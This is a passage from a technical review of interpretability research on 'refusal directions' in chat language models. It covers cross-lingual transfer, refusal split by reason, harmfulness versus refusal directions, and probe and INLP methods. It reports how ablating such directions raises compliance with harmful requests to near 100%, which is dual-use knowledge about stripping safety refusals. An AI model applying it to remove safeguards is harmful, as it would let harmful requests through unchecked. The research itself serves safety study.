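In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues give a reason for their caution about what the vector means. They took the directions from the chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models, which have had no chat training and simply continue a text. Harmful prompts already differed from harmless ones along these directions. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so the direction there more plausibly tracks something about the request, such as danger. Safety training may then have connected refusals to a distinction the model already made.

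The yoga reply fits this reading because the model both declined and described a harmless activity as dangerous. But it is only one reply, and chat models often mention danger when they refuse, so a direction that represented only refusal might produce the same words.

The evidence from base models also has limits. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, the harmful-versus-harmless direction before chat training only weakly resembles the later refusal direction. Both findings can be true, because harmful and harmless prompts can differ somewhat along the later refusal direction and far more along others. In that case, chat training would have used a small part of an existing distinction or changed it substantially.

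### Vectors that work in other languages

If the vector only captured peculiarities of the English prompts, it should fail on prompts in Thai or Arabic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by translating the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages. They computed directions from 128 prompts per group and measured the effect on 572 harmful requests in each language. They then translated the replies back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to judge whether the model had complied.

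Ablating the English direction raised compliance in every language and model tested. Ablating directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai, each in three models, brought compliance to nearly 90% or higher in every language in which the models normally refuse. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2 9B lowered compliance to 0% in most languages. Subtracting averages over German prompts always produces a vector, but it does not guarantee that the vector controls refusals in Thai, so the transfer between languages is a property of the models.

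Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the directions from different languages being roughly parallel. This supports the view that the models use much the same internal representation in every language. It is weaker evidence that refusal is one thing, because every language had translations of the same prompts. If requests about weapons and fraud each produced their own shift, regardless of language, the pooled vectors would still be parallel, because each would average the same kinds of harm in roughly the same proportions.

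The exception in the study was Yoruba, a language in which the models seldom refuse harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of them in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2 9B reduced compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, still well above the near-zero rates in the other languages. Wang and colleagues link such weaknesses to how poorly harmful and harmless prompts separate outside English, but the separation scores don't follow refusal closely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two groups separate better in Yoruba (0.317, where higher means better separation) than in German (0.218), although the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

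The Yoruba results don't show what happens when the contrast set itself comes from a language in which a model rarely refuses. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, first without any edit and then after ablating a direction from each language.

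| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian directions control refusal in almost every language. The Bashkir direction hardly affects refusal in English, and ablating it makes the model refuse Bashkir requests more often. The same difference-in-means method can therefore produce a vector that fails to control refusal or shifts it the wrong way.

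Raw compliance rates can mislead when a model already complies most of the time. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the largest increase that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, and 0 means that it had no effect. Ivanova's Tajik direction scores 0 on Tajik requests, but ablating it raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 24.7% to 71.9% ($\Delta = 0.63$) and with English requests from 4.9% to 33.2% ($\Delta = 0.30$). The Tajik direction therefore contains part of what controls refusal, although Ivanova concludes that neither it nor the Bashkir direction reliably affects refusal in any of the four languages.

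Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model has some capacity to refuse in both languages. The Bashkir and Tajik vectors are probably weak because the model answers most harmful prompts in these languages, so the average over them contains little of whatever leads to refusal. Poor translation is another possible cause. Ivanova used machine translation and checked the results through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she was least confident about the Bashkir prompts. The Bashkir and Tajik directions also resemble the English one more closely at other layers than at the one used for English, so part of the failure may come from where she read the activations. With one model and three added languages, the study can't separate these causes.

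## Same method, different prompts: refusals split by reason

The language experiments changed the language of the prompts but kept the reasons for refusal the same. Joad and colleagues varied the reasons. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of requests that a model might decline on different grounds. If refusal is one thing inside the model, these directions should have much in common, and intervening with any one of them should affect all kinds of refusals.

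### Eleven groups of requests

The requests come from four public benchmarks. Six groups concern safety or content policy: general harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and another set of safety-related requests from a benchmark called CoCoNot. Four more groups, also from CoCoNot, involve nothing dangerous. "Unsupported" requests ask for something the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). "Incomplete" and "indeterminate" requests leave out information or are too ambiguous to answer.

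The last group comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that only sound dangerous ("How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?"). Joad and colleagues label this group "over-refusal", but according to their appendix, they compared XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones. The resulting direction therefore contrasts dangerous requests with ones that only sound dangerous, so it has more to do with safety than its label suggests.

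For each group, Joad and colleagues computed the difference-in-means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Within each model, they read activations at the same place for every group. All the groups except XSTest share one pool of benign prompts, so differences between the directions come mainly from the prompts that call for refusal. Sampling noise has little effect, since directions computed from new samples of the same group had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

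### The angles between the directions

In Gemma, the average cosine over all 55 pairs of directions is 0.55. Joad and colleagues call values of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, but the directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, and those for incomplete requests and XSTest are almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

A clustering algorithm divides the directions into two clusters. One contains the six safety and policy groups and XSTest, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 between members. The other contains the four groups about inability or missing information, with an average of 0.64. The average between the two clusters is lower, at 0.42.

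Even 0.42 is far above chance, so it is tempting to conclude that all 11 directions share a refusal component. But the shared benign prompts can produce a cosine of that size by themselves. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the average activations of two groups of refused requests, and $\mathbf{o}$ the average of the benign prompts. If the three averages are all the same distance $d$ apart, then

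$$d^2 = \lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{o}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{o}\rVert^2 - 2\,(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{o})\cdot(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{o}) = 2d^2 - 2d^2\cos\theta,$$

which gives $\cos\theta = 0.5$. The averages form an equilateral triangle, and two sides of such a triangle always meet at 60 degrees. Two groups that have nothing in common except their distance from ordinary prompts can therefore yield directions with a cosine of 0.5. The average of 0.42 between the clusters gives no support to a shared refusal component. The cosines of 0.8 and 0.9 among many of the safety groups are much harder to explain this way.

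*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* addresses the problem of the shared reference point, also in Gemma. It compares harmful requests with requests about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", a category that Joad and colleagues left out. The directions that separate each category from neutral questions have a cosine of 0.25. On a further direction, fitted to separate the two refused categories without using the neutral questions, harmful requests score +81, self-referential ones −78 and neutral questions about +3. This confirms that the two refused categories differ. But neutral questions would also fall near the midpoint if the three groups were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the result doesn't show that the overlap of 0.25 comes from refusal. The study fitted each direction on only ten prompts per category.

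Differences between the benchmarks may also have affected the cosines. CoCoNot's safety group belongs to the safety cluster, so the clusters don't simply follow the source of the prompts. But its cosine with the four other CoCoNot groups averages 0.64, while the general harmful requests from WildGuardMix average only 0.24 with those same groups. WildGuardMix also supplied the benign pool, so a CoCoNot direction includes whatever distinguishes CoCoNot's writing from WildGuardMix's, and all five CoCoNot groups share that difference.

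Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions merely track the topics of the prompts. They had a language model label each prompt by subject without telling it which group the prompt belonged to, then merged the labels into 18 domains. The largest domain, violence and weapons, accounts for 12% of prompts. Politics and law appears in all 11 groups, and technology and health each appear in ten. No group is about a single topic, but the proportions of topics differ between groups, and such differences are enough to shift an average.

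In a second check, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts behind a direction to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction and added it while Gemma answered 50 harmful prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of replies citing inability from 6 to 26. Rewriting them as unclear requests had no such effect (14 before, 11 after), and neither did rewriting them as requests for unsupported media (6 before, 5 after). The three rewrites towards safety raised the number of safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33.

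The change from 6 to 26 is good evidence that a direction can represent a reason for refusing that is separate from topic. The other results are weak, especially because the "before" figures come from the unsteered model. Comparing them with results for the directions from the original prompts would have shown more clearly what the rewriting changed.

### Steering, and the ceiling on refusal rates

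Adding the directions tests whether these differences affect how often a model refuses. Joad and colleagues built a set of 200 prompts, with 100 that should be refused and 100 harmless ones that should be answered. Within each group, they chose 50 prompts that the unsteered model refused and 50 that it answered, so both refusal rates start at 50% and can go up or down.

At the strength reported for Gemma, all 11 directions raise both rates to between 92% and 100%. Most directions do the same in Llama and Qwen. The clearest exception is the direction from incomplete requests, which brings the rates to 65% and 70% in Llama and leaves them at 50% and 47% in Qwen, about where they started. Joad and colleagues conclude from the general pattern that the directions act as one control knob and differ mainly in their effect on how the model words its refusals.

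But we can't compare the directions when the model refuses everything. If one direction were twice as effective as another, both could still produce 100% refusal at a high enough strength. Joad and colleagues' results for weaker steering are therefore more informative than their headline figures. The table shows the range across directions in Gemma. "Danger" refers to the safety cluster, and "other" refers to the four groups about inability or missing information.

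| Strength | Refusal of harmful prompts, danger | Refusal of harmful prompts, other | Refusal of harmless prompts, danger | Refusal of harmless prompts, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 93–97% | 89–95% | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| Second | 95–99% | 91–96% | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| Third | 99–100% | 94–100% | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| Strongest | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

The directions differ below the ceiling. At the second and third strengths, every danger direction causes more refusals of harmless prompts than any of the other four. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in the same appendix that the curves "remain distinguishable at moderate strength" and become nearly identical in the high-strength limit.

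The directions may still act as one knob, with some needing more strength to achieve the same effect. The direction from humanizing requests reaches 66% refusal of harmless prompts at the third strength, and the direction from crime requests reaches it at the second. At those strengths, they produce almost the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, 100% and 98% respectively, as we would expect if they differed only in the strength they need. But Gemma's refusal of harmful prompts is already near its ceiling at the weakest strength, so there is little room for a difference between the directions to show.

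Llama is a slightly better test because its weak-steering results stay well below the ceiling. At the highest of those strengths, each of the 11 directions makes the model refuse 30% to 34% of harmless prompts. It refuses 56% to 60% of harmful prompts with the seven danger directions, and 46% to 55% with the other four. The gaps are only a few prompts per hundred, but they suggest that danger directions increase refusal of harmful prompts somewhat more than the others do, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

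The starting points make these figures harder to trust. Unsteered Gemma should, by design, refuse 50% of the harmless prompts, but the rate at the weakest strength is only 20% to 29%, and Joad and colleagues don't explain the drop. The results for Llama start at 44% and 26% instead of 50%. The results at weaker strengths are enough to reject the claim that all directions have nearly the same effect at any given strength, but not to measure precisely how much the effects differ.

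The wording of the refusals differs much more clearly, at least in Gemma. Joad and colleagues steered it on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused and had a language model classify the stated reasons. With the humanizing and unsupported directions, every refusal cited the model's own limits. With the incomplete direction, 76% treated the request as unclear. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and could not steal. The effect is less consistent in Llama and Qwen, where the humanizing direction most often produced refusals based on safety.

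*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* repeats this kind of test with a control. Adding a harmful-minus-neutral direction while Gemma answered questions about itself raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same length left it between 1.1 and 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. In the reverse test, adding the self-reference direction on harmful requests changed the wording much less. A direction can evidently affect the reason a model gives for refusing as well as whether it refuses, and a yes-or-no measure of refusal misses the reason.

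### Why ablation gives a different picture

Adding a direction can work well even if the direction only partly overlaps with whatever controls refusal. Suppose a single direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ controls refusal and an experimenter uses another direction, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, at an angle $\theta$ to it. Adding $\alpha\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ moves the activations along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ by

$$\alpha\cos\theta.$$

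With a cosine of 0.5, doubling the strength makes up for the poor alignment. Ablation offers no such adjustment. If the activation contains $c\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$, then removing $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ leaves a component along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ of

$$c\,(1-\cos^2\theta),$$

or 75% of the original when the cosine is 0.5. Eleven imperfect copies of one control direction could therefore all cause refusals when added while preventing few of them when ablated.

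The ablation results roughly fit this pattern. Joad and colleagues ablated each category's direction and tested the models on refused requests from all 11 categories together. In their main table, this turned 0% to 73.5% of refusals into answers, depending on the category and the model. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals into answers, which they take as evidence of a shared refusal core.

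The appendix undermines that comparison. The figures labelled as the mixture come from different procedures in different models. Qwen's 87.1% is for a direction computed only from WildGuardMix prompts, both harmful and benign. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five attempts with a filtered mixture. Plain mixtures, which take the same number of prompts from each group, did far worse on average.

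| Direction ablated | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective single category, main table | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| General harmful requests from WildGuardMix | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| "Mixture" in the main table | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Plain mixture, average of five attempts | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Another selection from WildGuardMix alone | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The plain-mixture row uses the better of two mixture sizes. With the other size, the averages are 27.0%, 29.6% and 43.3%. Among the single categories, the appendix lists the XSTest direction in Qwen at 91.8% instead of 73.5%. If 91.8% is correct, that single category did better in Qwen than any mixture.

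The safety results also don't match between tables. The main text says that ablating "the safety-derived direction" suppresses safety refusals but leaves many refusals in the other four CoCoNot groups. In the supporting table, Gemma's refusals fall from 100% to between 0% and 15% in the safety cluster, and to between 34% and 45% in the other groups. The direction behind these results can't be the WildGuardMix direction from the main table, which converted only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers. Joad and colleagues don't name the direction in the supporting table, but it may be one of the more effective ones from the appendix.

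The supporting table is also less clear for the other two models because it uses prompts that Gemma refused, and Llama might have answered some of them without any ablation. After ablation, Llama still refuses 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests but only 11% of its incomplete requests, which is the opposite of the pattern described in the text.

Could averaging alone give a mixed direction its reach? As calculated earlier, ablating the average of 11 perpendicular, equally long shifts would remove only about 9% of each one's squared length. The real directions overlap, so the average would remove more. With $c_{ij}$ for the cosine between directions $i$ and $j$, and assuming that all the shifts have the same length, the average has a cosine with direction $i$ of

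$$\frac{\sum_j c_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}}}.$$

Based on the published cosines for Gemma, ablating the average of the shifts would remove a mean of 61% of their squared length, ranging from 32% for XSTest to 93% for CoCoNot's safety group. Ablating the average could therefore affect much more than one category, but only because the shifts overlap, and part of that overlap may come from the shared benign prompts.

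This geometry still doesn't explain the ablation results. The direction from CoCoNot's safety group has a cosine of 0.96 with the calculated average, so ablating either should have much the same effect. But ablating the safety group's direction converted only 0.4% of Gemma's refusals into answers, compared with averages of over 40% for the plain mixtures. Variety in the reasons for refusal doesn't explain the gap either, because two directions made from WildGuardMix alone converted 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals.

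A difference in the benign prompts might explain it. The mixed directions and the effective WildGuardMix direction all use the same 32 benign prompts, while the single-category directions use others. Every difference-in-means direction depends on its benign prompts, so comparing mixed with single-category directions changes both the benign prompts and the mixing. Recomputing the 11 single-category directions with those 32 prompts would show how much of the mixed directions' reach comes from mixing.

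The single-category directions might also have worked better if Joad and colleagues had chosen each one from many candidates, as Arditi and colleagues did. Taking every direction from the same place in the model makes them comparable, but a category whose direction fails there may have a more effective one elsewhere.

Despite these problems, a difference between types of refusal remains. In Gemma, ablating the filtered mixture turned an average of 96% of refusals in the danger cluster into answers, but only 35% of those based on inability or missing information. The figures were 73% and 52% in Llama, and 57% and 40% in Qwen. The gap appears in all three models, even though the contrast set included both types. The Llama figures are again uncertain, because according to one table the test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused. Gemma's result is the strongest, and it counts against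 the kind claim for refusal in general, because the ablation removed nearly all refusals based on danger but left most of the others in place.

### Being harmful and being refused

Even among requests about danger, the usual contrast set combines two differences. Its harmful prompts are harmful, and the model refuses nearly all of them. Its harmless prompts are harmless, and the model answers them. If being harmful shifts the activations by $\mathbf{h}$ and being refused shifts them by $\mathbf{f}$, and the two shifts simply add up, the difference-in-means is

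$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{f}.$$

Adding more prompts of the same two types will not separate $\mathbf{h}$ from $\mathbf{f}$. That requires prompts the model gets wrong, both harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

In another appendix, Joad and colleagues compare all four combinations of harmful or harmless prompts, refused or answered. If the shifts add up, refused minus answered should give the same vector, $\mathbf{f}$, for harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine between those two vectors is only 0.28. Noise can't explain this, because repeated estimates of the same vector have cosines of 0.86 and 0.77. So either refusing a harmful request differs inside the model from refusing a harmless one, or other differences between the prompts distort the vectors. The second is a real possibility because the harmful requests a model answers are often milder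 than those it refuses, and the harmless requests it refuses often contain alarming words.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas or judging its sentiment. The direction for wrongly refused tasks varied by task and had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refused harmful requests. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced over-refusals less.

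The cosine of 0.41 is weak evidence for a common refusal component, because both directions come from subtracting the same average activation over benign prompts that the model answered. The unequal effect of ablation is better evidence that the two types of refusal differ. Maskey and colleagues also trained a classifier that told the two types apart perfectly from the first layer on, but they caution that it may have picked up differences in wording between their datasets.

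In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same four combinations to examine where in the prompt each difference appears. In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request, marking its end and the start of the reply. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole input, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

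At the end of the request, the activations for harmful prompts that the model answered resembled those for harmful prompts it refused, and the activations for harmless prompts it wrongly refused resembled those for ordinary harmless prompts. At the end of the input, activations were instead similar for prompts with the same outcome, whether or not the prompts were harmful. The activations thus reflect mainly harmfulness at the earlier position and mainly refusal at the later one, where most studies compute the refusal direction.

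Zhao and colleagues subtracted averages at each position and got a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The cosine between the two was about 0.1 in Llama 2. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction brought this to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. An experimenter who measured only refusals in Llama 3 could mistake either direction for the other.

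To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No". A stronger impression of harm should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests switched the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

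The test shows convincingly that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. If that direction increased both the model's impression of harm and its tendency to say "No", the two effects would push the answer in opposite directions and might cancel. The interventions also covered different tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the entire input because it had almost no effect when added only before the question.

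Their comparison of types of harm shows how averaging can make a direction less effective. They subtracted a harmfulness direction to make Qwen2 judge requests involving hate, harassment and violence to be harmless. The direction from that same category changed the answer for 100% of the requests, the one from political campaigning for 32%, and the average over all categories for 52%. The category's refusal direction was more similar to the refusal directions from other categories (average cosine 0.89) than its harmfulness direction was to their harmfulness directions (0.6).

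Other studies also find separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine between the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B varies with depth, and that they are decoupled in certain layers. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the change in activations that accompanies refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The harm signal is strongest in the middle of the network, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing towards the end. Joad and colleagues describe a study by Peng Zhang and Peijie Sun (2026) that also splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for refusing.

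Two separate directions can still belong to one process, in which the model detects harm and then refuses because of it. Reblitz-Richardson found support for this link by swapping parts of OLMo-3's activations that carry moral content. As the swapped part grew beyond a single harm dimension, the effect on the model's moral judgments kept increasing, but the effect on refusals levelled off. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on harm and little else in the model's moral knowledge.

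Such a process suggests a narrower version of the kind claim, in which different reasons for refusing all lead to one final step. The cosine of 0.89 between refusal directions for different dangers fits that version. The directions that Joad and colleagues computed fit it less well. They also come from the end of the input, after the request is complete, but the cosines between the danger directions and those for other reasons average only 0.42. The final step itself may differ by reason, or the activations may still carry the reason alongside a common decision to refuse.

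## Other ways of reading directions from the same activations

Joad and colleagues kept the calculation the same and changed the prompts. A researcher can also keep the activations the same and change the calculation that turns them into directions. If a model used one direction for refusal, or twelve, different calculations should ideally recover the same directions. Researchers have studied refusal with four main alternatives to the difference in means: linear probes, iterative nullspace projection, recursive feature machines and singular value decomposition. The leading directions from these methods often resemble the mean difference, though sometimes only loosely. The number of directions found ranges from one to about eighty, and much of that range comes from how analysts set up each method.

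### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from an activation. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each activation $\mathbf{x}$ a score and converts the score into a probability:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}.$$

Training compares these probabilities with the true labels and adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the errors stop shrinking. The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, divided by its length, is the probe's direction. Difference-in-means depends only on the two averages, but a probe also depends on how the activations scatter around them, because scatter causes errors that training tries to reduce.

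Suppose both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$. With $\mathbf{r}$ for the mean difference, the best probe then has weights proportional to

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{r},$$

which gives less weight to noisy entries. As an example, let the averages differ by (4, 2), and let the two entries vary independently with variances of 16 and 1. The probe's weights are (4/16, 2/1), or (0.25, 2), and their cosine with the mean difference is 0.55. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the mean difference sorts 73% of prompts correctly and the probe sorts 87%. The two directions are 56 degrees apart even though the groups differ by a single shift, so a wide angle between them is no sign of a second mechanism.

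The training settings also affect the angle between a probe and the mean difference. Most probes are trained with a penalty on long weight vectors to keep them from fitting noise. If training starts from zero with two groups of equal size, every probability is 1/2 and the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{w}$ is $-\mathbf{r}/4$, so the first adjustment is exactly along the mean difference. The weights keep pointing that way under a very heavy penalty, but can turn towards $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{r}$ under a light one. A probe can therefore agree closely with the mean difference because of the penalty.

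Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured the angle for refusals that concern missing knowledge rather than danger. Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, declined 147 of 784 factual questions and answered 402 wrongly. Kazei trained a probe to distinguish these two groups using the activation just before the reply. Kazei rescaled every activation entry to the same variance, kept the 16 directions along which the rescaled activations varied most, fitted a logistic regression to the resulting 16 numbers, and tested it on held-out questions. The probe beat the best classifier given only features of the question, such as its topic and any year it mentioned, by 7.4 percentage points, so it was using information beyond the question's wording.

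The probe direction and the mean difference were 63 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.45, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. Much as in the worked example, the activations behind wrong answers spread widely along nearly the same axis that joins the two averages, so the mean difference points along a noisy direction and the probe direction is rotated away from it. Kazei interprets the extra content in the mean difference as topic and recency. This is plausible because all 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended, while 156 of the wrong answers concerned earlier events.

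A direction that classifies refusals more accurately does not necessarily control them better. Kazei also fitted a probe to a slightly earlier version of the same activations, before the model's last rescaling step. This probe's direction separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other in the study, yet adding it had the least effect on how replies began. Adding the main probe direction had a much larger effect, and Qwen began its replies to nearly all of the wrongly answered questions with typical refusal wording such as "As of". Only about 30% of those replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals about as often.

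In Qwen, then, the direction controls the first word of a reply far better than it controls refusal. Kazei did not test whether the direction for missing knowledge is the same as the one for dangerous requests, so we can't assume the 63-degree angle applies to safety refusals.

### Removing one probe direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the probe. The analyst trains a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and removes its direction from every activation by multiplying with

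$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{I} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2},$$

then trains a new probe on what is left, removes that direction too, and continues until a new probe does no better than chance. The number of rounds is the number of directions that INLP assigns to the concept.

Ablating the mean difference makes the two averages equal, which by the LEACE theorem is enough to remove the information a linear probe could use, so a second round is never necessary. Removing a probe's direction usually leaves the averages unequal. In the worked example, they still differ by (3.69, −0.46) after the first round, and a second probe sorts 68% of prompts correctly. INLP therefore produces two directions even though the data contain only one shift.

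For ideal probes and normally distributed groups, the number of rounds has an exact value. After $k$ rounds, the removed directions span

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{r},\;\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-2}\mathbf{r},\;\dots,\;\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-k}\mathbf{r},$$

and INLP stops when this span contains $\mathbf{r}$ itself. That takes as many rounds as there are different variances among the principal axes along which $\mathbf{r}$ has a component. If the activations vary equally in every direction, one round is enough. If all 4,096 axes of a residual stream have different variances and $\mathbf{r}$ has a component along each, INLP needs 4,096 rounds to remove a single shift. In practice it stops much sooner, because the remaining difference becomes too small to detect with the available prompts. The count therefore depends on how unevenly the activations vary, how many prompts there are and how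 the analyst defines "no better than chance".

In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) report 22 refusal directions in Llama-3-8B and 26 in Qwen2.5-7B. By "refusal" they mean a persona, which is a role or style the model takes on when told to. They gave the models 350 maths problems with and without the instruction to be an assistant that refuses to answer, and averaged the activations over the whole prompt. The contrast is between two instructions, so it includes no harmful requests and no decision by the model about what to decline.

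They ran the same procedure on five other personas. In Llama, an assistant that uses emoji and an assistant that writes only in capitals also had 22 directions each, and the full range was 18 to 23. In Qwen the range was 26 to 36, with refusal the lowest of the six. The count of 22 therefore doesn't show that refusal has 22 parts, since by the same reasoning writing in capitals would also have 22 parts, which would be an odd conclusion.

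Malik and ElSherief also measured how much of each mean difference lay outside the INLP directions. For refusal it was 16% of the vector's length, so about 98% of the squared length lay inside. This overlap is weak evidence that the two methods agree, because INLP's stopping rule nearly guarantees it. Once no linear probe beats chance, the averages must be equal, which requires INLP to have removed all of $\mathbf{r}$, so a perfect run would put 100% of the mean difference inside. Some trace of the persona also remained. A linear probe on the remaining activations scored 50%, but two nonlinear classifiers scored 64% and 73%.

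The extra directions would matter more if they had different functions. To test this, Malik and ElSherief extracted directions from harmful requests, then suppressed progressively more of them on 170 new requests. The model often stopped refusing requests about fraud or hacking after the first few directions were suppressed, but requests about physical harm or harassment required suppressing more. Refusals of different kinds of harm may depend on different directions, or the model may refuse some requests more firmly, so that a larger edit is needed.

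The refusal subspace did poorly in a comparison with simpler methods. On maths problems in Llama, suppressing it lowered the refusal score by 4.3%, compared with 21.6% for a single mean-difference vector. For emoji, however, suppressing the subspace lowered the score by 54%, compared with 17% for the single vector.

In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) applied INLP to ordinary refusals of harmful requests in five chat models. They tested nullspace projection, which removes all the INLP directions, and counterfactual flipping, which reverses the activation's sign along them. Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the mean difference, while projection was consistently weaker. When they used only the leading INLP directions, the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before and most of the effect remained, so most of the directions INLP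 found had little to do with refusal.

The weakness of projection is puzzling because a complete set of INLP directions contains the mean difference, so removing the set should do at least as much as removing that one vector. Rocchetti (2026) suggests in *Removing refusal in LLMs*, an earlier write-up of the project, that projection may have been weak because it did not allow for the edits at earlier layers. The two edits also ranked differently in that write-up, where projection generally worked and flipping often damaged the text, so the ranking evidently depends on the details of the set-up.

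Rocchetti and Ferrara found that projection moves activations to a region between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moves them into the opposite cluster. They suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. But where the activations end up follows largely from the two formulas. If harmful prompts lie at +1 along a direction and harmless ones at −1, projection sends both to 0 and flipping swaps them. Flipping's stronger effect on behaviour is more informative, though it could arise because flipping moves each activation twice as far as projection does.

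Rocchetti reports that the first INLP direction closely approximates the mean difference and that later directions add more noise than signal. The first INLP direction is just a linear probe, so Kazei made the same comparison but found an angle of 63 degrees between the probe and the mean difference. The two projects used different models, studied different kinds of refusal and prepared the probe's inputs differently, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Rocchetti takes the result as support for a single refusal direction. It supports the view that one direction carries most of the linear signal at the point of measurement, but a heavily penalised probe would have matched the mean difference anyway.

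### Directions from a curved boundary

Probes and INLP separate harmful from harmless prompts with flat boundaries, while the recursive feature machine (RFM) allows a curved boundary and then collects the directions perpendicular to it. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, applied RFM to refusal with 720 pairs of prompts in several languages. The prompts in each pair have similar topics and sentence structure, such as a request for a plan to hack a government database and a request for a plan to secure one.

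The method first needs a measure of similarity between two activations $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

$$K_M(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})^\top \mathbf{M}\,(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})}\right).$$

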